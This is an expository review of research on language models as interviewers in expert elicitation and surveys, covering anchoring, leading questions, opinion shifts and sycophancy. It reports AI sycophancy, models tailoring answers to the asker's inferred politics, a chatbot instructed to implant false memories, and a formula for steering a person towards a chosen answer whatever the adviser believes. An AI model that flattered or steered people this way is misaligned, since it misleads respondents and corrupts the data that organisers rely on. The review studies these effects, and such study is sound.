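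The main tests used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025. In a repeat of a human study on ransomware, estimates from different roles played by the same model were 2.4 percentage points apart before the mediator's summary and 0.5 points apart after it. Estimates from different models playing the same role went from 4.8 points apart to 4.4. The summary added no new evidence about ransomware, so an organiser who used the final spread between one model's roles as a measure of uncertainty would be much too confident.

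Agreement among copies of one model may not improve their estimates. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) tested having models review each other's forecasts. This improved accuracy in groups of three different models, but not in groups of copies of the same model.

A number in the briefing also misled the simulated panels in *Scalable Delphi*. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30% of victims paid and that those who did paid $550,000. The question asked about the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the product of the two. The researchers found this by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

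None of this tests how an automated mediator affects human experts, because no human expert read its summaries. The human estimates in the comparison came from earlier, separate studies. People may well respond to a summary differently from a model. Between rounds, the spread within the human ransomware panel, as *Scalable Delphi* measures it, fell from 0.73 to 0.55, while the spread within the Opus 4.1 panel fell from 0.49 to 0.19. The models also tended to mention the panel's average in their written reasons, whereas the people moved towards it without saying so. An organiser who checks human experts' explanations for signs of anchoring will therefore probably miss it.

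### Seeing a model's number first

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on forecasting with AI assistants. Its 991 participants forecast six quantities in November 2023, including an exchange rate and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to reason like a very good forecaster. Another could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events happen. The control group could consult an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

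Average errors were 24% lower than the control group's in the group using the careful GPT-4 Turbo assistant and 28% lower in the group using the biased one, although the biased assistant's own forecasts were much worse. When asked directly about migrants, for example, the biased assistant gave a figure that was 471% too high, while the careful one gave a figure that was 20% too high.

Much of this odd result comes from a question about Bitcoin's "hash rate", the computing power of its network. Some people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price, and seeing the biased assistant's much larger numbers may have helped them avoid that mistake. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%.

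The results for groups are more worrying, since organisers of an elicitation usually want a single combined estimate. Schoenegger and colleagues also scored each group's median forecast. Without the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.11 with the careful assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant. The biased assistant therefore made the group's median less accurate, even though it made the average person more accurate. One explanation is that errors in the control group went in different directions and cancelled out, while the biased assistant shifted everyone's forecasts in the same direction. But the ranking of the three groups changes when the Bitcoin question is included, and Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about group accuracy.

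The experiment can't show how much the assistant's number changed anyone's forecast, because nobody recorded a forecast before consulting the assistant. Some people may have copied the number, and others may have benefited from talking the question through. GPT-4 Turbo is also old now, and a current model's numbers would probably be better.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) recorded a forecast from each of its 69 participants before showing them advice. They were playing a game about running a city, and the advice was a number that supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. They then forecast again, giving the advice a weight of between 0.55 and 0.65, and their final forecasts were more accurate. When they saw numbers from two AI sources, they gave their own first forecast only about a third of the weight.

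The 28 trained pathology experts in the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues are the participants who most resemble those in an expert elicitation. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing estimates from an AI image-analysis system, not a language model. Their final answers gave a weight of about 0.44 to the AI's number and 0.55 to their own earlier estimate. They became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because of inaccurate advice.

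The pathology experts gave the AI more weight when they were under time pressure and less when they had more professional experience. So experienced experts may be harder to anchor than the public if the interviewer doesn't rush them. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so practice or second thoughts may explain some of the improvement.

How much weight people give a number can also depend on whether they like it. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people received an AI's verdict without the probability behind it. They tended to stay close to their first view, and their response depended on how confident they were and whether the verdict confirmed that view.

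No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experts to a language model or a human facilitator and scored their probabilities on seed questions. The nearest comparisons involve other kinds of group work. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) found that an AI facilitator matched an expert one on task results and on how well participants felt heard, but it did not randomly assign participants to the two. *Facilitating Asynchronous Idea Generation and Selection with Chatbots* (2025) found that groups led by chatbots produced a similar share of notable ideas to a group led by a person. Both studies provide little evidence on whether a model would elicit better-calibrated quartiles.

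Testing the interviewer on simulated experts would be cheaper, but the results could depend on how the test is set up. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran 2,430 versions of an anchoring test on nine language models, varying details such as the instructions and how the anchor appeared, to show how these choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

### When the number is evidence

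Experts are sometimes right to move towards a model's number, so not every such shift is bias. If the other hospital did treat 50 patients and serves a similar population, the specialist should take that into account. The specialist should also consider the model's own estimate if the model forecasts well. An interviewer that withheld good evidence would get a more independent opinion but a less accurate estimate.

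Suppose the model's estimate of 50 is as reliable as the specialist's estimate of 30, and the two are independent. The best combination is halfway between them on the logarithmic scale, at about 39. Combining them also reduces the standard deviation from 0.60 to $0.60/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.42$.

| Case | Median | Quartiles | Chance of more than 60 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 30 | 20 and 45 | 12% |
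| Specialist pulled by an anchor | 36 | 24 and 54 | 20% |
| Specialist's estimate combined with independent evidence | 39 | 29 and 52 | 15% |

The evidence moves the median further than the anchor does, but it leads to a lower chance of running out of places because it also reduces the uncertainty. That reduction is justified only if the language model's estimate is independent of the specialist's, which is doubtful because the model may have learned from the same papers the specialist has read. In that case, combining the two estimates counts some of the same evidence twice.

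A probability from an AI can be useful even if it is inaccurate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) had 300 people judge the probability that images belonged to one of two classes. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's predictions, and finally made judgements on their own. Some saw probabilities from an overly cautious AI and others saw a corrected version. The overly cautious AI improved people's calibration, perhaps because its caution offset their overconfidence. If so, organisers would have to judge an AI's probabilities by their effect on the experts as well as by their accuracy.

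To measure how far a number mentioned by the model shifts an expert's estimate, the organisers need the expert's judgement from before the number appeared. Suppose the model mentions 50 patients at the start and the specialist then answers 36. The specialist may have first thought 30 and given the model's number a weight of 0.3, thought 22 and given it a weight of 0.5, or thought 36 and ignored it. The organisers can't tell which from the final answer alone. If the specialist had written down 30 first, they would know that the estimate had moved by six patients.

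On seed questions, the organisers could also check whether such movements improved the estimates. Experts who treat a number as evidence should move further towards it when it is accurate than when it is wrong, whereas experts who are anchored by it would move towards it in either case. They would also need some experts to revise without seeing any number, since people can improve an estimate just by thinking again.

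The first judgement is only useful if the interviewer hasn't already leaked a number during the training or the review of evidence. The model should also commit to its own number before it sees the specialist's. Liu and Sinchaisri work out mathematically what an adviser should recommend in order to bring someone to a chosen target. In the simplest case, the adviser states

$$S = I + \frac{r - I}{w}$$

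where $r$ is the target. To move the specialist from 30 to 36 when $w$ is 0.3, the adviser should say 50, whatever it actually believes. A model that knew the first judgement and wanted a particular answer could steer the specialist quite precisely.

People who write down a first judgement may become attached to it. Rosbach and colleagues note that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be reasonable for well-intentioned, independent advice, well above the typical 0.3. Someone who has just committed to 30 may therefore give good evidence too little weight. Organisers can avoid this by keeping the specialist's 30 and the model's 50 as separate estimates and combining them with a formula. The hospital could then see how much of the result came from the specialist, and change the weights if the model turned out to forecast poorly.

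## How wording and follow-up questions change stated opinions

An interviewer's wording can shift a respondent's stated opinion, even if it contains no numbers. Survey researchers usually divide answering into four stages: comprehension, retrieval, judgement and response. Suppose a pollster asks whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay in the United States legally "if certain requirements are met". The respondent first works out what the question means, including what the requirements might be. They then recall relevant information, such as a neighbour's story or a news report about crime. They weigh this information and finally choose an option, perhaps "somewhat agree" because it sounds more moderate than "agree".

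A follow-up question can affect any of these stages, but its most direct effect is on retrieval. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller argued that people carry many competing considerations in their heads and answer from the one or two that come to mind first. Blumenau (2025), in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?*, sets out what this predicts. Score each consideration $c_i$ from −3 (strongly against) to 3 (strongly in favour), and let the answer be the average of the $n$ considerations a person happens to recall:

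$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single consideration. Someone with six considerations in favour, scored 3 each, and four against, scored −3 each, has an average of 0.6. If they answer from just one of them, they will come out strongly in favour on some days and strongly against on others, with a standard deviation of 2.9. A neutral probe that brings three more to mind at random halves that spread and leaves the average where it was.

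Now suppose the respondent has thought of two considerations, and the interviewer's wording always brings up a favourable third. The expected answer becomes $(0.6+0.6+3)/3 = 1.4$. The respondent is still reporting honestly, but the interviewer has biased the sample of considerations behind the answer.

### One probe, worded three ways

Suppose a respondent says they would let undocumented immigrants stay, depending on the requirements. A neutral probe would be:

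- "What requirements do you have in mind?"

Here are two leading versions:

- "What requirements do you have in mind, such as having no criminal record?"
- "What requirements would be strict enough for you?"

Both questions can influence the answer, although they sound helpful. The first mentions criminal records, which the respondent might not have thought of, so the organisers can't tell how many people would have raised them unprompted. The second assumes that the respondent wants strict rules, so someone who had been thinking of a short form and a small fee may now feel they should name something tougher.

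### The Ohio State experiment

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether an AI interview changes people's answers to ordinary survey questions. The researchers, most of them at Ohio State University, recruited 2,243 Americans online between 6 and 11 December 2024. They used two Pew Research Center questions with seven answer options each, the immigration question above and one asking whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the United States.

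The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five groups:

- Closed questions only, with no follow-up.
- Each closed question, then a fixed "Why do you hold this position on this issue?"
- Each closed question, then an AI interview about the answer.
- An AI interview on each issue, then the closed question.
- AI interviews only.

The AI was instructed to find out why people held their views, how strongly they held them, and whether counter-arguments might change their minds. It could ask up to three follow-up questions, one at a time, and none could be leading. Near the end of the survey, after questions about personality and politics, everyone answered both closed questions. Most people were answering them for the second time.

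On average, the AI interviews produced 0.75 more reasons per person than the fixed question on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. People also wrote 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, making their answers more than twice as long as those to the fixed question. The survey took about 14 minutes with the AI, compared with under 7 for closed questions only. Everyone received the same $3, yet satisfaction was only 0.06 points lower with the AI on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

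A language model sorted and counted the reasons. It labeled individual answers accurately, with four clear mistakes in a check of 300 labels, but was poor at judging how common a reason was. In one summary of why people supported letting immigrants stay, it rated family and humanitarian concerns as highly prevalent and the lack of a criminal record as moderately prevalent. In fact, 49% of supporters had cited the lack of a criminal record, and fewer than 14% had cited family and humanitarian concerns.

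People who talked to the AI before seeing the closed question on immigration were 0.35 points more supportive on the seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57), about a third of the distance between "somewhat agree" and "agree". There was no such shift on tariffs.

The wording of the two questions may explain the difference, though the experiment didn't test this. The immigration question doesn't specify the "certain requirements", and in several of the published transcripts the AI asked people to name them. People who have just listed their own conditions may read the closed question as asking about those conditions, which makes it easy to agree. The tariff question has no similarly unspecified term. If this explanation is right, the interview changed how people interpreted the immigration question and may not have changed their views on immigration at all.

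Only the people in the group that talked first were told in writing that they had now thought the issue through, which may also have affected their answers. The tariff result is also less secure because about one in six people in that group didn't finish the second interview. A "next" button appeared too early, and they apparently took it to mean they were done.

The order of the closed question and the AI interview also affected which reasons people gave, as expected if the interview affects which reasons they recall. Supporters of tariffs who answered the closed question first were more likely to mention domestic production, while those who began with the AI were more likely to mention protecting jobs. Austin and colleagues compared how often people mentioned each of 41 reasons and found reliable differences between the two orders for about nine, compared with about two expected by chance.

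### Changed answers and more extreme ones

Some people change their answers between the start and end of a survey even without follow-up questions, so the table compares two groups with a third that got no follow-up. It shows how much more often people in those two groups changed their answers, and how much further their answers moved from the middle of the scale. Brackets give 95% intervals.

| Difference from closed questions only | Fixed "why?" | AI follow-up |
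|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, immigration (percentage points) | 6 (2 to 11) | 13 (9 to 18) |
| Changed answer, tariffs (percentage points) | 3 (−1 to 7) | 8 (4 to 11) |
| Rise in extremity, immigration (scale points) | 0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | 0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Rise in extremity, tariffs (scale points) | 0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | 0.045 (0.020 to 0.090) |

The increases in extremity are tiny. A rise of 0.064 is equivalent to about six more people in every hundred moving one step towards an extreme than one step towards the middle.

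Ohio State University wrote in its summary, *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025), that the AI interview "actively shaped" the opinions it was measuring. It did not mention that, on immigration, the single fixed question had made opinions more extreme by almost the same amount. Only the AI interview's effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the two estimates are so close that this is not evidence that the effects differ. Explaining an opinion, whether to anyone or in an empty text box, may be enough to make it more extreme.

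On both issues, people changed their answers roughly twice as often with the AI as with the fixed question. The gaps look too large to be chance, so the AI seems to have had an effect of its own. But the cause could be the number of questions, since the AI could ask three follow-ups and the form asked one. A group that got three fixed questions would have helped to settle this.

### Whether giving reasons changes opinions

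Blumenau tested the effect of giving reasons, without using AI, in a two-wave survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK. Half of them wrote down their reasons before stating their position on each of six political issues, and the other half only stated their positions. On average, writing reasons had almost no effect on how far people disagreed with each other or on how stable their answers were between waves. These estimates were precise and held in two separate samples. Giving reasons made people's positions on different issues slightly more consistent with each other in one sample, but not in the other.

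Timing may explain why this result seems to conflict with the idea that explaining an opinion makes it more extreme. Blumenau's respondents gave their reasons before committing to an answer, whereas people in the two Ohio State groups in the table picked an option first and then had to explain it.

Blumenau contrasts two theories of how reasons relate to opinions. In Zaller's theory, reasons cause opinions, so recalling more reasons should make people's answers steadier and less extreme. In the other, people quickly form an opinion from how the issue makes them feel, then produce reasons to justify it. If so, someone who has just ticked "agree" and must explain why will mostly look for reasons to agree. After finding three, they may feel that "strongly agree" is more accurate.

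The rise in extremity at Ohio State fits this second theory better, as do Blumenau's null results. The order effect on immigration fits the first theory, unless people were only reading the question differently. The two studies also differed in country, issues and how they measured extremity, so comparing them can't show which theory is right. A better test would use one issue and randomise both whether people commit to an answer first and whether they give their reasons on a form or to an AI.

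Neither the quick answer nor the considered one is clearly the true opinion. A pollster trying to predict next week's vote might want the quick answer, because few voters will have explained their views to an interviewer before voting. A government designing an immigration scheme might prefer to hear from people who have worked out what conditions they would accept. The two kinds of answer aren't interchangeable, so if a polling company adds an AI interview before a question it has asked for ten years, a shift of a third of a point could come entirely from the new format.

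Question order may also have affected answers in other studies of AI interviewing. In the German migration study *AI Conversational Interviewing*, all 571 respondents discussed migration with the AI before answering standard survey questions about it. The same order shifted immigration answers at Ohio State, so the survey answers may differ from what people would have said without the interview. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, people were interviewed before they faced the moral dilemmas, and the researchers acknowledge that the interview may have primed their choices. They also asked the fixed follow-up questions only after the dilemmas, which makes it harder to compare fixed and tailored questions.

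Interviews can also produce opinions where there were none. The Ohio State instructions told the AI to find out which way people leaned if they said they neither agreed nor disagreed. Among people who were neutral on tariffs, those who got the fixed question were more likely to write that they didn't know enough to say, while those the AI interviewed gave more definite positions. One person told the AI that they wanted to see how tariffs worked out. The AI asked what they were uncertain about, then what effects might shape their opinion later. The person finally answered "Not sure", but someone more obliging might have invented a view.

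### Standardised and conversational interviewing

For decades before language models existed, survey researchers argued about how much an interviewer should say. In standardised interviewing, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written and lets the respondent interpret it. If the respondent is confused, the interviewer may repeat the question or offer a neutral phrase, but may not explain what the question means. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer says whatever it takes for the respondent to understand the question as its designers intended.

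In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, Conrad and Schober give the example of someone who has bought a lamp and is asked whether they have bought any furniture. A standardised interviewer leaves them to decide whether a lamp counts, so two people who bought the same lamp may give opposite answers even though they heard the same words. A conversational interviewer tells them whether it counts. In a series of studies, conversational interviewing made answers more accurate when people's circumstances, like the lamp purchase, didn't clearly fit the question.

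Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, compared standardised and conversational interviewing in a national sample. Interviewers called people twice and asked the same factual questions from government surveys each time. According to the University of Michigan's summary, people whose second interview was conversational changed their answers more often than those whose second interview was standardised, and their reasons for changing fitted the official definitions better. The conversational interviews also took longer. Conrad and Schober concluded that "more standardized comprehension may require less standardized interviewer behavior".

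At Ohio State, too, the more talkative interview led more people to change their answers. Conrad and Schober could count the changes in their study as improvements because the government has an official definition of furniture. The phrase "certain requirements" has no official definition, so an interviewer who explained it would be writing a new question. If the interviewer let each respondent decide what the phrase meant, as the AI did, people who chose the same option would be endorsing different policies. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* notes that survey researchers still lack a systematic understanding of how well conversational AI works for factual questions compared with opinion questions.

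Expert elicitation is closer to the furniture question. Five-year survival after the leukaemia treatment tisagenlecleucel, for example, depends on how the analysis treats patients who later had a transplant. An interviewer who can't tell doctors which figure the organisers want will get estimates of two different quantities and may mistake the difference for disagreement. A model should therefore be free to explain definitions to experts, but only those the organisers have written down, because it may otherwise define the quantity differently for different experts.

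The traditional objection to conversational interviewing is that interviewers will explain questions differently, which would raise interviewer variance. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers and rarely made them depend much more on who asked. This is reassuring for teams of human interviewers, but a single model could give every respondent the same mistaken explanation.

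### How often models ask leading or double questions

Models follow interview scripts well. Tirumala and colleagues reviewed three studies of AI voice interviewers and found no reports of a system inventing questions or asking them in the wrong order. Problems arise when models write their own follow-up questions.

Austin and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, check the Ohio State interviews against the instructions. About half broke at least one rule. In more than 95% of those, the AI had asked a double-barrelled question (two questions in one). Only a little over 60% of respondents answered both parts, so roughly a fifth of all interviews probably lost an answer this way. The voice bot in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* tended to ask double-barrelled questions too.

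In an expert interview, asking two questions at once could make the answer uninterpretable. If a model asks a doctor for the lowest plausible survival rate and how confident they are in it, and the doctor says "70%", the organisers can't tell which question the doctor answered.

The Ohio State instructions made the interviewer likely to ask about two things in one question, because they allowed only three questions to cover the person's reasons, feelings, strength of opinion and openness to counter-arguments. Austin and colleagues suggest splitting up the topics or allowing more questions.

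More serious violations were rare. GPT-4o flagged the AI for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back on their opinions in about 5%. These figures may be too high, because many of the flagged remarks were requests for examples or extra details about the topic. But correction and pushback are cruder forms of influence than the leading probes above, so a check for them could miss a presupposition in a question.

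Four respondents complained of bias. Austin and colleagues printed the four interviews in full and found little sign of it. One of the four strongly opposed letting undocumented immigrants stay. The AI asked whether everyone must "strictly follow" the procedures regardless of personal circumstances, and whether there were any exceptions. The respondent stood by their answer, and the AI asked about exceptions again. That wording makes the respondent's position sound harsh, and asking twice suggests that the first answer was unsatisfactory. However, the AI also asked a supporter, in two consecutive turns, when they would not support letting people stay. It seems to have pressed both sides, as one would expect from the instruction about counter-arguments.

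*InterviewPlayground* (Ivey, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to count leading and unclear questions. Five AI interviewers, all using GPT-5.4 mini, interviewed 450 people on three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and the use of AI at work. Questions that embedded an assumption counted as leading, and double-barrelled questions as unclear.

Three people with experience in qualitative research didn't fully agree on which questions were leading or unclear. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.68 with each other on leading questions and 0.62 on unclear ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which counted these questions, agreed with their median judgement about equally well (0.70 and 0.60). Counts like these are good enough to compare interviewers, but any single label could easily be wrong.

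Ivey and colleagues also ran the same interviewers with simulated respondents. The average number of leading questions in each simulated study had a correlation of 0.98 with the number in the matching human study. The correlation was still 0.93 when a model with only 0.8 billion parameters played the respondents, although that model poorly predicted how much relevant material real people would provide. This suggests that leading questions depend mostly on the interviewer's design and the topic, and only a little on what the respondent says. If so, organisers could catch many of them before interviewing people.

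One of the five systems, InterviewGPT, tended to repeat a question when it didn't get a full answer. One person told it, "This is the sixth time you've asked me the same question". They stuck to their "no", but a less stubborn respondent might have changed their answer to make the questions stop.

A newer model won't necessarily behave better under the same instructions. Before the German migration study, the researchers tried replacing GPT-4o with the newly released GPT-5. It asked too many follow-up questions, lost focus and made the interviews far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. They had refined their instructions on GPT-4o, and GPT-5 might have done well with different ones.

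*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* proposes a check, separate from the instructions, in which the system tests each question before asking it to see whether it is a single question and whether it follows up on the last answer. The same check could look for presuppositions. Checking would delay a spoken interview, so the system would have to do as much of it as possible while the respondent was still talking.

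## When the interviewer agrees with the respondent

An interviewer usually comments on each answer before asking the next question. These comments can steer the respondent even if every question is neutral, and a sycophantic model's comments will tend to be too favourable.

Suppose the hospital that can treat 60 leukaemia patients a year has the model interview a second specialist, who says next year's number will probably be between 28 and 34 because demand has been fairly steady. The model calls the range impressively precise and says it makes sense given how stable demand is. The specialist agrees that demand is very stable. The model then asks which number is most likely, given that stability, and the specialist says 31, with quartiles of 29 and 33.

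The specialist offered a tentative view, and the model praised it and restated it more firmly. The specialist committed to the firmer version, and the model assumed it was true in the next question. The model never used SHELF's challenge about values just outside the range, which might have reminded the specialist that a neighbouring hospital was about to stop offering the treatment. A log-normal curve through these quartiles gives a less than one in a billion chance of more than 60 patients, compared with 12% for the first specialist.

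### Sycophancy and acquiescence

Acquiescence, the yes-saying seen in the NORC chatbot survey, comes from the respondent rather than the model, and even a printed questionnaire can trigger it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, count 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test, a widely used political quiz, so someone who agreed with everything would score as right-wing. In the hospital interview, the model's remark about stable demand was sycophantic, and the specialist's yes may have been acquiescence.

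Acquiescence moves respondents towards whatever the interviewer proposes, so reversing the proposal should reverse the error. Sycophancy instead moves them further in the direction they already lean. Suppose that, on a scale from −3 to 3, half the respondents score 1 and half score −1. If an agreeable interviewer pushes everyone one point further, the scores become 2 and −2. The public now looks twice as divided, but organisers who check only the average will miss the change because it is still zero.

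Chat models are probably sycophantic partly because developers train them on human ratings of their replies, and raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest other possible causes. For example, a model may treat a stated hunch as a request for supporting examples, or favour replies consistent with what the person has said.

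Instructions can reduce sycophancy without removing it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on two-option questions where the user had stated a view and a neutral model would agree about half the time. The model agreed 72% of the time by default and 55% when told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test on personal and social situations, it accepted the user's assumptions without question in 50% of replies by default and 20% with the instruction. An interviewing model given that instruction might still base a follow-up question on an assumption it should have checked.

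### Which statements models agree with

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions and added a user's opinion in 21 wordings. The most influential wording presented the opinion as shared by the user and the model, saying what "we think" and asking what "we" think the answer is. When the opinion was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy from 57% to 28%, while no other wording lowered it by more than 16 percentage points. The "we" wording may have had such a large effect because the model was continuing a text in which it had already agreed.

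Models were also more likely to follow users who said they were very sure than users who said they weren't. This is bad for elicitation, because overconfident experts most need to be challenged. Claiming to be an expert made almost no difference. Models also gave in more often on hard questions. In science and technology, a wrong suggestion made them abandon a correct answer 47% of the time on the hardest questions and 11% on the easiest. Organisers interview experts about questions that are harder still. However, Seo and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, and the larger ones were better at resisting wrong opinions.

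Models also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ strongly. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. This fell to 14% to 43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85% to 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

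The smaller shift towards Democrats may reflect what the models assumed about the person by default. On 30 of the most divisive questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. The models may also have treated the opening line partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative.

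Both studies measured the models' own answers and had no human respondents, so they can't show that an interviewer would change what people say. But a model that adapts its opinions to the listener might also adapt its follow-up questions, and its influence would then differ between groups. If the true gap between the parties is 20 points and the model moves each side three points towards the view it associates with their party, the survey will show a gap of 26. Organisers can lower this risk by asking about party and other background at the end of the interview, although respondents may reveal these details earlier.

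### False memories in a witness interview

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to an interview. The researchers showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One, for example, mentioned where the robbers had dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. One group used a form, another talked to a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on their answers. The table shows how many of the five false details people then reported remembering, on average.

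| Type of interview | Soon afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 1.82 | 1.84 |

The two chatbots asked the same questions, so the comments added about half a false detail per person. The leading questions alone had a larger effect, since people in the scripted chatbot's group remembered on average 0.8 more false details than those who had no interview. The 36.4% figure for GPT-4 is the average share of the five details, though Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users misled. The differences between groups shrank over the week, perhaps because the follow-up questionnaire also mentioned the false details.

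Chan and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to confirm the false details and cast doubt on correct answers, so it didn't behave this way spontaneously. When one person wasn't sure that any robber had a tattoo, GPT-4 replied that this did not match the records, which is pressure rather than sycophancy. The person later reported seeing a tattoo. The experiment shows that an interviewer's comments can alter memories, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary interviewer would make such comments. No one appears to have repeated it with a newer model.

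### How agreement affects confidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed political topics with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. The agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views and more certainty than the disagreeable ones did. One-sided facts caused this effect, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An interviewer that praises answers but offers no facts may therefore do less harm. People also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, which is another reason not to rely on respondents' ratings.

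Agreement can also affect how people judge their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher than the others did on a seven-point scale of how much they were in the right.

Naveed and Fain found less of an effect when 200 people discussed three policy topics with GPT-5.4 mini. Confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between the versions told to agree and the one told to put accuracy first. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, again with no clear difference between versions. Talking about an issue may increase confidence regardless of who is listening. But each version had only about 50 participants, so the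 study could have missed a modest effect.

Batista and Griffiths used a task with a correct answer, asking 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". GPT-5.1 then supplied more sequences. It might offer 8-10-12 to confirm that guess or 2-8-14 to contradict it, both of which fit the true rule.

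When GPT-5.1 chose sequences without special instructions, 6% of people found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. The results were similar when Batista and Griffiths told it to confirm people's guesses (8% and 10 points). When the sequences came from a random list, 30% found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points, although more people in this group gave no final rating. An interviewer could make the same mistake by reminding the hospital's specialist only of years when about 30 patients needed treatment.

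A perfectly rational person can be misled in this way if they wrongly assume that the model's agreement is informative. Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that relapses mostly stop after two years, and assumes that a well-read model would agree 80% of the time if this were true and 40% of the time if it were false. After the model agrees, the odds are

$$\frac{0.7}{0.3}\times\frac{0.8}{0.4}\approx 4.7$$

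which is a probability of 82%. After three agreements that the doctor treats as independent, it is 95%. But if the model would have agreed with anything, its agreement is not evidence and the doctor should still be 70% sure.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that these errors can cancel out across a group. Suppose everyone starts with the same evidence $d_0$, proposes a hypothesis with a probability equal to their belief in it, and receives an example $d_1$ chosen to fit that hypothesis. The average belief in any hypothesis $h$ then stays the same:

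$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h\mid d_0,d_1)\big]=p(h\mid d_0)$$

When the model agrees with each expert, each becomes more certain of their own hypothesis. If those hypotheses differ, averaging the distributions of a large panel could hide the errors by cancelling them, but an organiser with only one expert would get the full error. The errors also don't cancel if all the experts propose the most likely hypothesis, because the model then pushes them all in the same direction.

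### Praise from human interviewers

The main argument for a warm interviewer is that people tell it more, which matters because respondents leave out a lot. In one comparison with medical records, people with chronic illnesses failed to report about 45% of their recorded conditions. Marquis and Cannell, in *Effect of Some Experimental Interviewing Techniques on Reporting* (1971), trained interviewers to respond to each reported symptom or illness with a phrase such as "That's important". People reported about 25% more health problems, including embarrassing ones. But these interviewers also smiled more and asked longer questions, and nobody checked whether the extra reports were true.

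Marquis, Cannell and Laurent addressed both problems in *Reporting Health Events in Household Interviews* (1974). Interviewers questioned about 400 women in the Detroit area, smiling and making eye contact with all of them but using the approving phrases with only half. The researchers then compared the women's answers with information from their doctors. The phrases made reports of chronic conditions more accurate among women who hadn't finished high school, but less accurate among those who had.

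Many of these differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers could only guess why they occurred. The less educated women did not seem less able to report their conditions accurately. One suggestion was that the more educated women took the approval as a sign that this was a social conversation, and so concentrated less on accuracy. If that is right, praise might be particularly unhelpful with experts, but household interviews from 1968 are weak evidence for how a cardiologist would react to a language model.

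The interviewers in both experiments gave approval only when someone reported a health problem. Saying "That's important" after every yes and never after a no rewards saying yes, even though the phrase sounds neutral. The 1974 study was therefore designed to detect invented illnesses as well as forgotten ones. An interviewer can be warm without creating this incentive by thanking people for their time and effort and responding to every answer in the same way.

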